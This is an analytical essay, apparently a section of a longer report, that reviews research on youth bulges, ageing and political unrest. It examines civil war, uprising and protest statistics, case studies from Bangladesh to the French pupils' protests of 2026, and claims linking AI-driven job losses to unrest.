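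The result from Acemoglu and colleagues calls for some caution. They measure the young as a share of the whole population, the measure that hid the effect in Urdal's rerun. By their own account, the medical advances barely changed the size of the young cohorts, so their instrument isolates the effect of population and reveals little about the effect of age. Their data also leave out almost all of sub-Saharan Africa, where Ludwig found his result, because most countries there have no reliable records of causes of death from the 1940s. They mention one attempt to fill this gap, by Markus Brückner, who used droughts in 37 African countries and found that a 5% increase in population raised the risk of civil conflict by about six percentage points. That is close to Ludwig's figure per 1% of young men, so Ludwig may have measured the effect of either youth or population size.

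Their explanation is scarcity. Population growth increased conflicts over natural resources and had no effect on other conflicts, and it mattered in slow-growing countries but not in fast-growing ones. Within Mexico, the municipalities that gained most people from the campaign against malaria had more violent protests in the 1960s, mainly about resources, and more still where there was drought. In their model a group compares two amounts:

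expected gain from fighting = (net share of land it expects to win) × (total land rent) − (fraction of wages lost) × (wages).

More workers on the same land push rents up and wages down, which makes fighting more profitable. The number of workers matters only through its effect on rents and wages. A machine that replaced workers would also raise the return on property and lower wages, and this could happen even in a country with a shrinking population. Acemoglu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and another part of their argument suggests the opposite. They expect less fighting in industrial economies, because violence easily disrupts factories and supply chains and a person's skills are hard to seize. Rebels would find a data centre harder to exploit than a diamond field.

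### Jobs, schools and small generations after large ones

Several researchers think that a young population raises the risk of conflict only under certain economic conditions. In Urdal's 2004 data, a country with more than 35% youth and a shrinking economy had about twice the risk that its youth share and other characteristics would predict. In *Rebellious Youth* (2018), Gerling tested changes in unemployment, the closest measure to a labour shock in these studies. In a sample of 119 countries, she found that rising unemployment was more likely to trigger violent conflict where the young cohort was large. Restrictive labour rules, poor political institutions and ethnic tension also strengthened the link between a large young cohort and conflict. Her unemployment result is the most direct statistical support for the idea that ageing makes job losses less likely to lead to armed conflict.

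Bricker and Foley argue in *The Effect of Youth Demographics on Violence* that a youth bulge alone does not generate violence. Using data on 166 countries from 1996 to 2010, they replaced the youth share with the Youth Risk Factor, the number of people aged 17 to 26 divided by the labour force, and found that it had a large effect on conflict. In the decade before Tunisia's 2011 revolution, the country's youth share was close to the world average, but its Youth Risk Factor was more than one standard deviation above average.

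The Youth Risk Factor divides the number of young people by the labour force, which consists of people who have a job or are looking for one. If automation led a quarter of a country's labour force to stop working and looking for work, the ratio would rise by a third with no change in the number of young people. But the ratio is also high where few women work for pay, so it may partly reflect low female employment. Bricker and Foley also use an unusual outcome measure, which adds up intensity scores for all of a country's disputes, including peaceful ones and those with neighbouring countries. Uganda, for example, scores 13 for 2009 from six separate conflicts. Their result is therefore more about tension in general than about war.

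Researchers disagree about whether expanding education raises the risk of conflict when youth cohorts are large. Bilal Barakat and Urdal studied 120 countries from 1970 to 2000. According to Urdal's summary, they found that large cohorts of young men raised the risk of conflict more where few of them had been to secondary school, but found no sign that rapidly expanding education was dangerous. Weber found that growing youth cohorts combined with expanding education often led to more violence, even where youth unemployment was low. Ibrahim's *Political Violence and Youth Bulges* (2019), which covers 159 countries from 1971 to 2008, also concluded that the effect of youth depends heavily on high unemployment and education.

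The studies counted different things, which may explain some of this. Barakat and Urdal looked at outbreaks of armed conflict, whereas Weber counted deaths and included terrorism. In Urdal's 2006 article, it was terrorism that rose when higher education expanded quickly. Frustrated graduates may be more likely to join a small clandestine group than a rural rebel army. If so, a sudden loss of jobs for educated workers could lead to political killings that would not appear in a count of civil wars. This could happen even without a large young generation, because small groups need few recruits.

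Ageing countries pass through a "youth bust", in which a small generation follows a large one. A bust might seem likely to bring calm. In *Youth Bulges, Busts, and Doing Business in Violence-Prone Nations*, Marcus, Islam and Moloney (2008) found, like Urdal, that bulges were associated with more violence, and complained that scholars had paid little serious attention to the fall in birth rates that produces busts.

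Urdal and Bo Malmberg studied 175 states from 1950 to 2007. Large young cohorts strongly raised the risk of armed conflict in countries where the number of children was still growing fast. In countries where births had fallen sharply and a smaller generation was coming, the association was negative but not significant. Urdal suggests that this second group includes both countries that turned their large workforce into economic growth and countries that did not. A large young generation therefore seems less dangerous when a small one follows it, though Urdal and Malmberg measured the effect of the large generation, not that of the smaller one.

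### A geriatric peace?

Deborah Jordan Brooks, Stephen Brooks, Brian Greenhill and Mark Haas made the same argument about wars between states in a 2018 article, and Haas made it again in his 2025 book *The Geriatric Peace*. Cincotta (2019), in *Article Review 126*, reports that the four used conflicts from 1960 to 2001 and found that the risk drops steeply as societies age, on each of four demographic measures. Measured by median age, however, the risk peaks near 20, at about 4 conflicts per 1,000 yearly observations, and is lower in the very youngest countries, which contradicts any simple rule that more youth means more war. Cincotta reran the models and found so few cases at the young end that the curve there changes greatly depending on which countries are included. He also notes that countries have tended to become stable democracies at a median age of about 29, so the fall in risk after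 30 might reflect democracy, or the peacefulness of democracies might partly reflect age. He warned that ageing powers could use their technology and institutions to extend their reach, as Russia had, and three years later Russia, with a median age of about 40, invaded Ukraine.

Forecasts of civil war have so far been no more accurate. Urdal and Malmberg used population projections to estimate that demographic change could cut the risk in sub-Saharan Africa by 40% by 2050 and bring the Middle East and North Africa almost down to Europe's level. In 2013, researchers in Oslo published two scenarios, one in which the share of countries at war declined slowly and one in which it stayed constant. The share rose instead, and by 2016 a larger proportion of youthful countries was in conflict than in any year of the previous two decades. The prediction held for mature countries. Cincotta finds that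 fewer than 10% of them have been in conflict at any time since 2000.

That low figure could be due as much to wealth and strong government as to age, and the data make it hard to separate their effects. In Urdal's sample, young people averaged 30% of adults, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Japan today, at just under 11%, is about three standard deviations below that average. His estimated slope comes mainly from differences among countries between about 20% and 40%, so applying it to Japan or Germany assumes that the same slope holds below that range.

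Ibrahim's raw counts suggest that it may not. He sorted his observations into ten groups by youth share.

| Youth share of adults (%) | Civil wars | Coups | Riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–18 | 10 | 3 | 217 |
| 18–21 | 11 | 4 | 171 |
| 21–25 | 9 | 16 | 187 |
| 25–29 | 18 | 13 | 199 |
| 29–31 | 18 | 35 | 191 |
| 31–32 | 17 | 47 | 187 |
| 32–33 | 28 | 51 | 177 |
| 33–34 | 37 | 67 | 166 |
| 34–36 | 42 | 64 | 139 |
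| 36–44 | 17 | 20 | 124 |

Civil wars become much more common when the youth share rises above 32%, then drop by more than half in the youngest group, as wars between states do. Below 25% the number is flat, with as many civil wars in the oldest group as in each of the next two. On these counts, a country's risk of civil war falls considerably as its youth share drops from 35% to 25%, and hardly at all after that. Riots show the opposite pattern and were most frequent in the oldest group. The counts have no controls, and newspapers probably report riots more fully in rich democracies, but the results are roughly what one would expect if ageing changed the form of unrest without removing it.

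These data include almost no cases of a country with an old population suffering a severe economic shock, which is the case that matters most for AI. The nearest examples are the successor states of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia in the early 1990s. Urdal noticed that they had many conflicts even though their young cohorts were extremely small, and he added a separate variable so that they would not distort his results. In most versions of his model, their risk of conflict in the five years after the breakup was five to eight times what their other characteristics predicted. Because the states had collapsed along with their economies, leaving borders and armies in dispute, this figure does not show what mass unemployment alone would do in an old country with a working government.

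## Cross-country statistics on protest and unarmed uprisings

A country with an old population may have few civil wars but still have many demonstrations, and Ibrahim's riot counts are some evidence of this. Researchers have also counted unarmed uprisings and anti-government demonstrations in most countries since 1950, which allows a more direct test. If ageing redirects unrest, unarmed uprisings and demonstrations should become more common as armed revolts become rarer. If ageing only reduces unrest, all three should become rarer.

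Much of this research comes from one group at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, where Andrey Korotayev heads a laboratory that monitors political instability. The group has revised its results several times, in ways that affect its conclusions.

### The form an uprising takes

In *Dangerous Youth*, Ustyuzhanin, Zinkina and Korotayev (2023) found support for their hypotheses that armed uprisings are more likely in countries with a large youth bulge and that unarmed ones are more likely where the median age is high. They think the rise in the world's median age may help explain why a growing share of uprisings is unarmed. The end of the Cold War is a rival explanation, because it came during the same decades and changed which rebels could find a foreign sponsor.

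An unarmed uprising can still be violent. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley showed that participants in most campaigns classed as non-violent used a good deal of violence. The Egyptian revolution of 2011 and the Ukrainian one of 2013–14 are examples. The HSE group therefore writes "unarmed" where other scholars write "non-violent".

The 2023 finding applies only to uprisings that have already begun. How often unarmed uprisings occur depends on two things:

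chance of an unarmed uprising = chance of any uprising × share of uprisings that are unarmed.

Age could change either factor. The invented figures below, given per 1,000 years of observation, compare a young country with two possible versions of an older one.

| Country | Armed uprisings | Unarmed uprisings | All uprisings | Unarmed as % of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 12 | 8 | 20 | 40 |
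| Older, unrest dampened | 3 | 6 | 9 | 67 |
| Older, unrest redirected | 3 | 15 | 18 | 83 |

The unarmed share is higher in both older countries than in the young one. In the first, people revolt less both with and without weapons, but armed revolts fall by a larger proportion. In the second, people revolt nearly as often as in the young country, but without weapons. The unarmed share alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the 2023 result does not establish redirection from armed to unarmed revolt.

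### Whether an uprising happens at all

A year earlier, the group had studied the chance of an uprising in the Russian-language article *Демографические факторы как предикторы революционных ситуаций* (Ustyuzhanin, Zhodzishskaya and Korotayev, 2022). They used about 250 revolutionary episodes between 1950 and 2019 from NAVCO, a list of violent and non-violent campaigns that the American political scientist Erica Chenoweth helped to create. In their logistic regressions, the risk of an armed uprising fell as the median age rose, while the risk of an unarmed uprising first rose and then fell.

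On this evidence, ageing redirects unrest at first and reduces it later. The later effect matters most for Japan and Germany, but the evidence for it is thinner. Very few countries had a median age above 40 before about 2000, and nearly all that did were rich democracies, whose citizens can remove a government by voting. NAVCO also includes only campaigns that aim to change the regime or win self-determination. A march by a million pensioners against a pension cut would not count, so unarmed uprisings could fall while ordinary protest rises.

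Other studies have reached mixed results on unarmed uprisings. Korotayev, Musieva and Zhdanov (2024), in the review *Количественный анализ социально-демографических факторов революционной дестабилизации*, collected nine statistical studies that included the youth share or median age, and sorted every model in them by the sign and significance of its estimate. The models agreed that younger countries had a higher risk of armed uprisings. For unarmed uprisings, the most common result was that younger countries had fewer of them, but some models gave a positive or a curved relationship. The review counts models, not studies, so a paper with ten versions of its regression has ten times the weight of a paper with one.

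Korotayev and his co-authors doubt that a shrinking young generation causes unarmed uprisings. They argue that in poor and middle-income countries, ageing coincides with growing cities, more schooling, higher incomes and more open politics, each of which makes unarmed uprisings more likely. If a model leaves some of these changes out, their effect appears to come from ageing. The researchers conclude that ageing in these countries mainly makes an uprising less likely to be armed. They find it plausible that further ageing in the richest countries lowers the risk of both armed and unarmed uprisings.

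Ustyuzhanin, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Factors of Nonviolent Revolutions' Onset*, offer another reason for the mixed results. They put the main suspected causes of unarmed uprisings into a single model, over a longer period than earlier studies had covered. Most of these suspected causes, including the youth bulge, income, urbanisation, economic growth and the level of democracy, had curved relationships with the risk of an uprising.

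An ordinary regression can miss curves like these. If the yearly risk of an unarmed uprising is 1% where young people are 20% of adults, 2% where they are 30%, and 1% again where they are 40%, the best straight line through those three points is flat, and a researcher who fits one will conclude that age makes no difference. A researcher who samples only the younger half of these countries will find that youth lowers the risk, and one who samples only the older half will find that it raises the risk.

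In the 2025 results, unarmed uprisings are most likely in populous, upper-middle-income countries with a young and corrupt regime that is neither a full democracy nor a full autocracy. A long-serving leader, an educated public, a history of protest, and very low or very high economic growth also add to the risk. Most rich countries with old populations lack several of these features, so their risk is low for reasons that have little to do with age. The growth result is more directly relevant to AI, because an economy would still record very high growth if output rose rapidly while wages stagnated.

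The largest gap in the research is on inequality. Korotayev and colleagues found only one regression study of inequality and revolution, by Marie Besançon in 2005. It covered armed revolutions, and many of its models linked inequality to more of them, but a good number did not. Korotayev and colleagues found no such regression for unarmed uprisings. A machine-learning exercise by members of the group associated high income inequality with unarmed uprisings but did not test whether the association is weaker in older populations.

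### Demonstrations and the sign reversal

Demonstrations are far more common than uprisings, and their participants need not want a new regime. *«Non-Violent, but Still Dangerous»* (Romanov and Korotayev, 2019) takes its counts of demonstrations from the Cross-National Time-Series archive. The archive defines an anti-government demonstration as a peaceful public gathering of at least 100 people, called mainly to oppose the government or its policies.

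The raw pattern favours redirection. Romanov and Korotayev sorted their observations into ten groups by the share of adults who were aged 15 to 29. Countries had about one demonstration a year in the three oldest groups, where that share was below 34%, and about one every three years in the three youngest, where it was above 42%.

They then fitted a model for counts,

log(expected demonstrations) = a + b × (youth share of adults) + controls,

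with separate terms for each country and each year. Without controls, b was −0.036, so an extra percentage point of young adults went with about 3.5% fewer demonstrations. They then added income, population, urbanisation, education and how democratic the regime was. The estimate became +0.036, or about 3.7% more demonstrations per point. Measuring youth as ages 15 to 24 gave the same reversal, from −0.045 to +0.042. Both pairs of estimates were statistically significant. The model showed no threshold above which a large young generation suddenly became more dangerous, which matches Urdal's result for armed conflict.

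A small invented example shows how a sign can reverse like this.

| Country | Setting | Youth share of adults (%) | Demonstrations per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rural autocracy | 48 | 4 |
| B | Rural autocracy | 40 | 2 |
| C | Urban democracy | 32 | 14 |
| D | Urban democracy | 24 | 10 |

The two older countries have four times as many demonstrations as the two younger ones, but within each setting the younger country has more. Young countries have fewer protests here because most of them are rural autocracies, where protest is difficult and dangerous. If B became an urban democracy as it aged, it would have more protests, and someone looking only at age would attribute the increase to ageing. If C aged and nothing else changed, it would have fewer.

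Romanov and Korotayev found the same pattern in real countries. Countries with younger populations had more demonstrations, both among the richest democracies and among the poorest autocracies.

Their explanation for the reversal is that modernisation brings cities, education, income and democracy along with fewer births. Their estimates support only part of this. With everything else held constant, each extra percentage point of urban population went with about 4% more demonstrations, and more democratic regimes also had more. But higher income and more university students went with fewer. Since all four factors are scarcer in young countries, omitting one can hide a positive effect of youth only if that factor encourages protest. On these figures, urbanisation accounts for most of the hidden effect.

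Adding the controls also shrank the sample from 8,131 observations to 5,378, because many countries and years lacked data on income or education. Part of the reversal may therefore come from comparing a different set of countries.

The estimate with controls is the relevant one for a rich country whose cities and schools have stopped growing. It implies that if the share of adults aged 15 to 29 fell by five percentage points, demonstrations would fall by only about 16%.

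### What happened when the group tested it again

A second study did not reproduce even that modest effect. *Urbanization, the Youth, and Protest* (Sawyer, Romanov and colleagues, 2021), which Korotayev also co-wrote, covered 98 countries from 1950 to 2010 and counted riots together with demonstrations. With similar controls, an extra percentage point of young adults was associated with about 1.5% fewer protests. The estimate was not statistically significant, and its margin of error was from about 4% fewer to 1% more. The earlier estimate of 3.7% more is well outside that range.

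They then let the effect of youth depend on how urban a country is, and found that urbanisation strengthens it. Their coefficients imply that one more point of young adults changes the number of protests by roughly

−6.6% + 0.093% × (urban percentage of the population).

The estimated effect of the youth share on protests is negative until about 71% of people live in cities. More than three-quarters of the country-years in the data fall below that level, and there the model links more young people to fewer protests. Sawyer and his co-authors emphasise the positive interaction between youth share and urbanisation and do not discuss this turning point. In a country that is 85% urban, a five-point drop in the youth share would reduce protests by about 6%.

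The paper's other two models are the most informative about ageing. Sawyer and colleagues measured young city-dwellers as a share of all adults and as a share of urban adults. These shares were 39% and 53% in Jordan in 1989, and 2% and 51% in Burundi in 1980, where hardly anybody lived in a city. The share of all adults strongly predicted protest, with about 9% more protests for each additional percentage point, but the share of urban adults did not predict protest.

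The first measure rises when a country urbanises, even if its people get no younger, and the model has no separate term for urbanisation. The second depends only on how old city-dwellers are. On this evidence, having many people in cities encourages protest, but there is little sign that their age matters. Sawyer and his co-authors intended the second measure as a contrast and predicted that it would fail, because their theory requires young people and large cities together. They also accept that young urban populations can hardly explain the wave of protests in most developed countries in the early 2010s.

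Romanov and Korotayev found only one earlier study on the subject, by Adrian Ang, Shlomi Dinar and Russell Lucas in 2014, which came from outside the Moscow group. It also found no link between the youth share alone and non-violent protest. A link appeared only where internet and mobile phone use was high.

### Whether an uprising succeeds

Age structure may also affect what an uprising achieves. Anisin (2025), in *Are Youth Bulges Necessary for Regime Transition?*, examined 58 cases of revolutionary mobilisation between 2000 and 2022 and concluded that a youth bulge is necessary but not sufficient for regime change. Movements in countries with young populations succeeded in two ways, through armed or unarmed violence in undemocratic countries and through non-violent resistance in democratic ones.

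His method, fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, looks for combinations of conditions instead of averages. The researcher scores each case from 0 to 1 on every condition and on the outcome. A condition X counts as necessary for an outcome Y if

sum of min(X, Y) ÷ sum of Y

is close to 1, which means that wherever the outcome is strong, the condition is at least as strong. A condition that nearly every case shares will pass this test automatically. By the same formula, having a capital city is necessary for revolution. If most of the 58 countries were young, as countries with uprisings usually are, the result adds little.

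Anisin also measured the youth bulge as the percentage of the population aged 0 to 14. Few children that young join uprisings. The measure tracks recent births, so after a country's birth rate collapses, it can fall for years while the share of young adults is still rising. His result fits the idea that countries with older populations rarely overthrow their regimes, but it cannot show that age is the reason.

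### Protest and the economy

All of these studies treat the economy as a control variable, but when studying a labour shock, the economy's effect on protest matters as much as the effect of age. In *Protests*, Cantoni, Kao and colleagues (2023) assembled 1.2 million protest events in 218 countries from 1980 to 2020, using GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports. The protest category includes demonstrations, strikes and violent protests. Because news coverage has expanded greatly, they divided the number of protests by that of all other events recorded in the same country and year.

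Researchers found that a country's income, growth, youth unemployment and inequality only weakly predict whether it will have protests in a given year. The links were even weaker in autocracies and weak democracies. People's values and political interests were much better predictors of which individuals take part. If unrest closely followed the business cycle, that pattern should appear in these data, so the weak links count against forecasting protests directly from the unemployment rate.

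Even if cross-country data show little link between unemployment and protest, that is limited evidence against the idea that AI could cause unrest. A national average can hide a shock that falls on one group. Unemployment might rise by one point because every industry shed a few workers or because one profession disappeared, and only the second gives people a shared grievance and colleagues to organise with. Event counts can also hide differences in size, since a hundred people outside a ministry and a million people in the capital can each be recorded as one protest. A country whose protests became larger but no more frequent would therefore seem unchanged.

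Cantoni and his co-authors also compared political systems. In the 1990s and 2000s, protests made up about 10 of every 1,000 events both in mature democracies and elsewhere. After the Arab Spring of 2011, the rate settled at about 13 in autocracies and weak democracies but stayed at 10 in mature democracies. Protests in mature democracies last longer, however. Among movements that lasted at least ten days, 48% of those in mature democracies continued beyond the fifteenth day, compared with 33% elsewhere. Most countries with old populations are mature democracies, so their protests may be fewer and more persistent. Police crackdowns could also produce the difference in persistence, regardless of age, and Cantoni and his co-authors favour that explanation for the faster decline of protests in autocracies.

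Five of the nine studies in the 2024 review came from the HSE group. The other four were by Mark Beissinger, by Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder, by Cincotta and Hannes Weber, and by Salma Shaheen. Cantoni and colleagues describe nine public databases of protest that cover at least 25 countries and five years, and these could provide the independent check that this subject needs. A second machine-coded database, ICEWS, shows the same jump in protest outside the mature democracies after 2011. Age structure is not among the country-level predictors that Cantoni and colleagues list, but adding it would take little work because the UN publishes population by age for every country. It would be harder to find enough old countries in which large numbers of people had lost their jobs.

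## Countries that do not fit: quiet young populations and restless old ones

Young protesters brought down the governments of Bangladesh in August 2024, Nepal in September 2025 and Madagascar a month later. Their median ages are about 26, 25 and 19, so these countries roughly fit the statistical link between youth and unrest. But Malawi and Zambia, with median ages of about 18, are younger than all three and have never had a civil war. Hong Kong, France, Serbia and the United States have old populations by world standards and have had some of the largest protests of the past decade.

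### Three governments that fell

Bangladesh is the closest fit to Goldstone's account of educated people without suitable positions. In June 2024 a court restored a rule that reserved 30% of government jobs for the families of veterans of the 1971 independence war. About 400,000 graduates competed each year for some 3,000 posts in the senior civil service. Students began to demonstrate against the quota, and the police and supporters of the ruling party attacked them. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people died in six weeks, most of them shot by security forces. On 5 August crowds converged on the capital, the army would not stop them by force, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India.

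In Nepal, a ban on social media set off the protests, and many people saw it as an attempt to silence critics. The Stimson Center's *What's Behind the Global Gen Z Revolution?* reports that repression by security forces left 72 people dead. It puts youth unemployment at 20%, money sent home by emigrants at 27% of GDP, and foreign debt payments at 29% of government revenue. The prime minister resigned the day after the first killings. His interim successor was Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice whom young protesters had backed in a vote on the chat platform Discord.

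Protesters in Madagascar wanted running water and electricity. The UN counted at least 22 deaths. An elite army unit then changed sides, the president left the country, and the unit's colonel took power. A data set that separates uprisings from coups could therefore list Madagascar under either.

In all three countries the government fell when soldiers stopped defending it, the condition Goldstone adds to youth and grievance. Similar movements in Kenya, Morocco and Indonesia did not bring down the government, although the Stimson Center notes that Kenya and Morocco reversed unpopular policies. People remember the countries where a government fell, but more than fifty countries have a median age of 25 or less.

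### Young and calm

Most youthful countries are at peace in any given year, so a calm one needs less explaining than it seems to. Malawi and Zambia are more unusual because their calm has lasted so long. In the Uppsala data that Urdal and Cincotta used, neither has had an internal conflict deadly enough to count since both became independent in 1964. (Zambia's worst episode, the fighting between government troops and the Lumpa church, came a few months before independence and killed hundreds.)

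Some of this may be luck. Suppose a youthful country runs a 2.5% risk of a new conflict each year, the figure used earlier to illustrate Urdal's estimate. Its chance of getting through 62 years without one is

0.975⁶² ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. Among fifty such countries, around ten would have a record as clean as Malawi's even if nothing set them apart.

Government policy can also explain why some young countries stay quiet. *Demographic Security Comes of Age* (Cincotta, 2004) lists what states do when they have more young adults than jobs. They recruit young men into the army and internal security forces, repress dissent, or encourage people to work abroad and send money home. With enough investment, they can also create jobs. Hastings Banda, who ruled Malawi until 1994, did the first three. He enrolled young men in a paramilitary movement, the Young Pioneers, and banned opposition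 parties, and for years tens of thousands of Malawians worked in South African mines. Zambia, a one-party state from 1973 with its own copper mines, stayed peaceful even after the copper price collapsed and the jobs disappeared.

Neighbouring Mozambique suggests another reason. Its population is about as young as Malawi's, and its civil war from 1977 to 1992 killed up to a million people. Rhodesia and then South Africa sponsored the rebels. Banda kept on good terms with the South African government, and nobody armed a rebel movement against him. Zambia also avoided civil war, though it sheltered South African and Rhodesian exiles and suffered raids for it, so foreign sponsorship can't be the whole explanation.

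Both countries have had unrest. Riots over food prices in Zambia in 1990 killed more than twenty people, and within eighteen months the president had allowed a competitive election, lost it and left office. In Malawi, demonstrators spent months protesting against the 2019 election result, often with soldiers protecting them from the police. In February 2020 the constitutional court annulled the result, and the opposition won the rerun. Malawi's median age is under 18, yet its people used the courts and an election to pursue a grievance that might have led to rebellion elsewhere. Young populations can settle grievances this way, but only where people think a court or an election can change something.

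### Large protests in old societies

Cincotta wrote in 2004 that none of the world's ageing countries had yet had unusual political instability. Four later movements show how large protests in such countries have since become. The lower counts in the table come from police or ministries, except in the United States, where analysts added up local reports. The higher counts come from organisers or, in Serbia, from an independent group that counts crowds.

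| Movement | Median age | Largest day | Turnout | % of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow Vests, France | 41 | 17 November 2018 | 282,000 (official) | 0.4 |
| Hong Kong | 45 | 16 June 2019 | 338,000 to 2 million | 4.5 to 27 |
| Serbia | 44 | 15 March 2025 | 107,000 to 325,000 | 1.6 to 5 |
| "No Kings", United States | 39 | 18 October 2025 | 5 to 7 million | 1.5 to 2 |

Hong Kong's movement was the most violent of the four and had the youngest protesters. It began against a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China. Researchers from several local universities surveyed thousands of marchers at the protests that summer and found that about half were in their twenties, an age group that makes up roughly an eighth of the population. In July, several thousand older people held a "silver-haired" march in support. Protesters threw petrol bombs, and the police fired tear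 gas and live rounds. Two people died, a student who fell in a car park near a clash and a 70-year-old cleaner hit by a brick. The police arrested more than 10,000 people. The government withdrew the bill, opposition candidates won 17 of the 18 district councils, and in June 2020 Beijing imposed a security law that ended the movement.

The Yellow Vests were middle-aged. They occupied roundabouts across France to oppose a rise in fuel tax and then the cost of living. French social scientists questioned 166 of them for a study that *Le Monde* published in December 2018. The respondents' average age was 45, only 6% were under 25, and nearly half had never demonstrated before. Eleven people died, mostly in road accidents at the blockades, and around two dozen protesters lost an eye to police weapons. President Macron cancelled the tax rise and announced about €10 billion of help for low earners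 and pensioners.

In Serbia, students led the protests and older people joined them. A concrete canopy at the Novi Sad railway station collapsed in November 2024 and killed 16 people, and students who blamed corruption occupied their universities. Teachers, farmers, lawyers and pensioners joined their marches, which were peaceful for months, apart from attacks on the students, until clashes with the police and ruling-party supporters in August 2025. The prime minister had resigned that January, but the president, Aleksandar Vučić, who holds the real power, refused the students' demand for an immediate election.

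The American crowds protesting against Donald Trump are known for being old. Kalder (2025), writing in UnHerd, describes wheelchairs and faltering chants at a Texas protest, and a smaller protest that ended by lunchtime. He compares the marchers with the communist pensioners he saw in Moscow in the 1990s, and thinks both governments could ignore crowds that old. His evidence is what he saw at a few events. The sociologist Dana Fisher, who surveys such crowds, found that the median age among protesters in Washington in October 2025 was in the mid-forties. The national marches were almost entirely peaceful, though in January 2026 federal agents shot dead two people in Minneapolis, both aged 37, during an immigration operation that residents were protesting against.

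Trump answered the October marches with an AI-generated video of himself dumping excrement on the protesters from a plane, so Kalder is right about the immediate response. But people who march can also vote, and ABC News (2026) projected in November 2026 that the Democrats had gained seven Senate seats and control of the chamber. The marches may not have caused those gains, since the same anger could have led to both. The Yellow Vests, whose average age was 45, won one of the largest concessions of any recent French movement.

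Whether these crowds were old depends on the comparison. The Yellow Vests' average of 45 is above the French average of 41, but the second figure includes children, who don't normally occupy roundabouts. If 22% of the population are under 18, with an average age of 9, the average French adult is

(41.4 − 0.22 × 9) ÷ 0.78 ≈ 50.

The Yellow Vests were therefore about five years younger than French adults in general. The median American adult is in their late forties, so Fisher's marchers were also slightly younger than average. They look old compared with the crowds of the 1960s because the American population has aged.

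All four days in the table fell on a weekend. People with jobs can march on a Saturday without losing pay, so layoffs would enlarge such marches less than the earlier example of the one-day march implied. Losing a job frees people on weekdays, when few of these marches happen, so any increase in turnout would have to come from grievance over the layoffs.

These cases refute the claims that mass unrest is impossible in a society with a median age above 40 and inevitable in one with a median age of 18. They cannot be used to estimate how often unrest occurs because, like Goldstone's list of revolutions, they leave out the countries where little happened. They also do not show whether Serbia would have had more unrest with a younger population.

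### What French pupils asked for in 2026

France's median age is about 42, yet pupils were among the first to take part in its protests of autumn 2026. On 17 September teachers at a high school in Créteil, a suburb of Paris, went on strike over unfilled posts, and pupils and some parents joined them, according to Kapitál's *French youth are in the streets* (2026). Within weeks pupils had blockaded nearly a thousand schools. The first big marches drew about half a million people by one count and 266,000 by the government's. Most of the people the police detained were minors.

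The violence was worse than in most recent French movements. Protesters attacked the police with fireworks and set fire to buses and dozens of school buildings. A 15-year-old lost an arm when a stun grenade exploded in his hand as he threw it.

The pupils had specific complaints. In *France's students in revolt*, Bouchardon (2026) describes collapsing ceilings, rats and a shortage of chairs in schools north-east of Paris. He cites a May 2026 teachers' union survey of 623 schools, 78% of which had recorded temperatures above 30°C. Half of all schools began the year with at least one teacher missing. Pupils and teachers asked for more staff, smaller classes and repairs, and later for an inquiry into the police. By November, high school and university students were also calling for more university places and the abolition of Parcoursup, the national platform that allocates them.

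The closest thing to a survey of the pupils is a government consultation held that autumn. Meirieu (2026), in *Le mouvement lycéen d'aujourd'hui*, compares it with one he ran in 1998. Both times pupils wanted more say in running their schools, a better balance between study and the rest of life, and decent toilets. In 1998 they also asked for fewer lectures and more help with their work, but in 2026 they hardly mentioned teaching methods. Meirieu attributes this to more urgent problems, such as absent teachers and Parcoursup, the university admissions platform. The pupils who responded may not be the ones who blockade schools, but the two groups' demands match closely.

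Adults then brought their own demands. On 5 November unions called a general strike for higher wages, tax reform and better schools, and teachers, hospital staff and rail workers marched with the students. The Irish Times' *Hundreds of thousands march in cities across France* (2026) calls the demonstrations largely peaceful. Two days later the interior ministry counted only 146,000 people, according to Henshell's *France protests* (2026). Vračar's *France Strikes* (2026) puts the next public-sector strike, on 17 November, at half a million, with a separate pensioners' march planned for that Thursday. Her figure and the ministry's are not comparable, because unions and the ministry have always counted differently. If the two sides disagreed by as much in November as in October, half a million would be about 266,000 by the ministry's count, so the movement had not clearly shrunk. The government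 had offered public-sector workers small pay rises, which the unions rejected as crumbs.

Bouchardon observes that the French had seemed to be directing their anger into the coming presidential election until a group that votes little or not at all took to the streets. Most pupils are too young to vote, and they lose no wages by missing a day of school. In a country with an old electorate, elections can give adults an outlet for their anger, but not people who cannot vote.

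### Protests that commentators tied to AI

Several writers have looked to AI to explain this unrest. GZERO Media's *The kids are not alright*, from late 2025, names AI as the top reason young people cannot find work and connects youth unemployment with the Gen Z protests, including Nepal's. Its evidence on AI comes from richer economies and includes a 50% fall in British advertisements for software and IT jobs between 2020 and 2025. Nepal's economy is largely informal and depends on workers abroad, and the Stimson Center explains the country's revolt without citing AI. GZERO also reports that the global youth unemployment rate was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2020.

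Mark (2026), in *AI is starting to hit young workers*, a post on an investment blog, concedes that the French protests are officially about education. His direct evidence of concern about AI is one student quoted in *Le Monde*, who feared climate disasters, AI taking all the jobs and the country's political future. AI is only one of that student's three fears, and Mark does not show how many others share it.

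A commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) offers a fuller theory, based on work by Wang Tianfu, a sociologist at Tsinghua University. Wealth grows the longer people hold it, so in an ageing society it gathers among the old, and pensions and the high turnout of older voters keep it there. AI widens the gap because it lowers the value of labour, which is most of what young people have to sell, and because a few companies with mostly older owners hold the data and algorithms. The commentary treats withdrawal and rioting as two responses to the same situation, with young people turning to the streets when they can no longer withdraw. This is a version of the redirection argument, and it could be true of French society in general, but it does not show that the pupils were thinking about AI when they asked for teachers.

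French sociologists also think the causes go deeper than the demands, but they identify older ones. In *Comment être lycéen*, Dubet and Duru-Bellat (2026) call the demands legitimate and then point to diploma inflation (qualifications lose value as more people hold them) and a meritocracy that pupils experience as humiliating. In *Jouer sa vie à 17 ans. Paroles de lycéen·nes*, Blanchard and Saccomanno (2026) use interviews held since 2020, mostly with fairly privileged pupils, to describe the strain of having to plan a future so early. The interviews began two years before ChatGPT's release, so at least some of this anxiety predates current AI systems.

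In 2006, young French people protested for weeks against a contract that would have let employers dismiss workers under 26 without giving a reason, and the government dropped it. No similar demand about jobs stands out in 2026. AI may still matter indirectly, since a pupil who expects fewer good jobs has more reason to fear a bad result from Parcoursup. Testing this would take a survey that asked both marchers and pupils who stayed in class about their job prospects.

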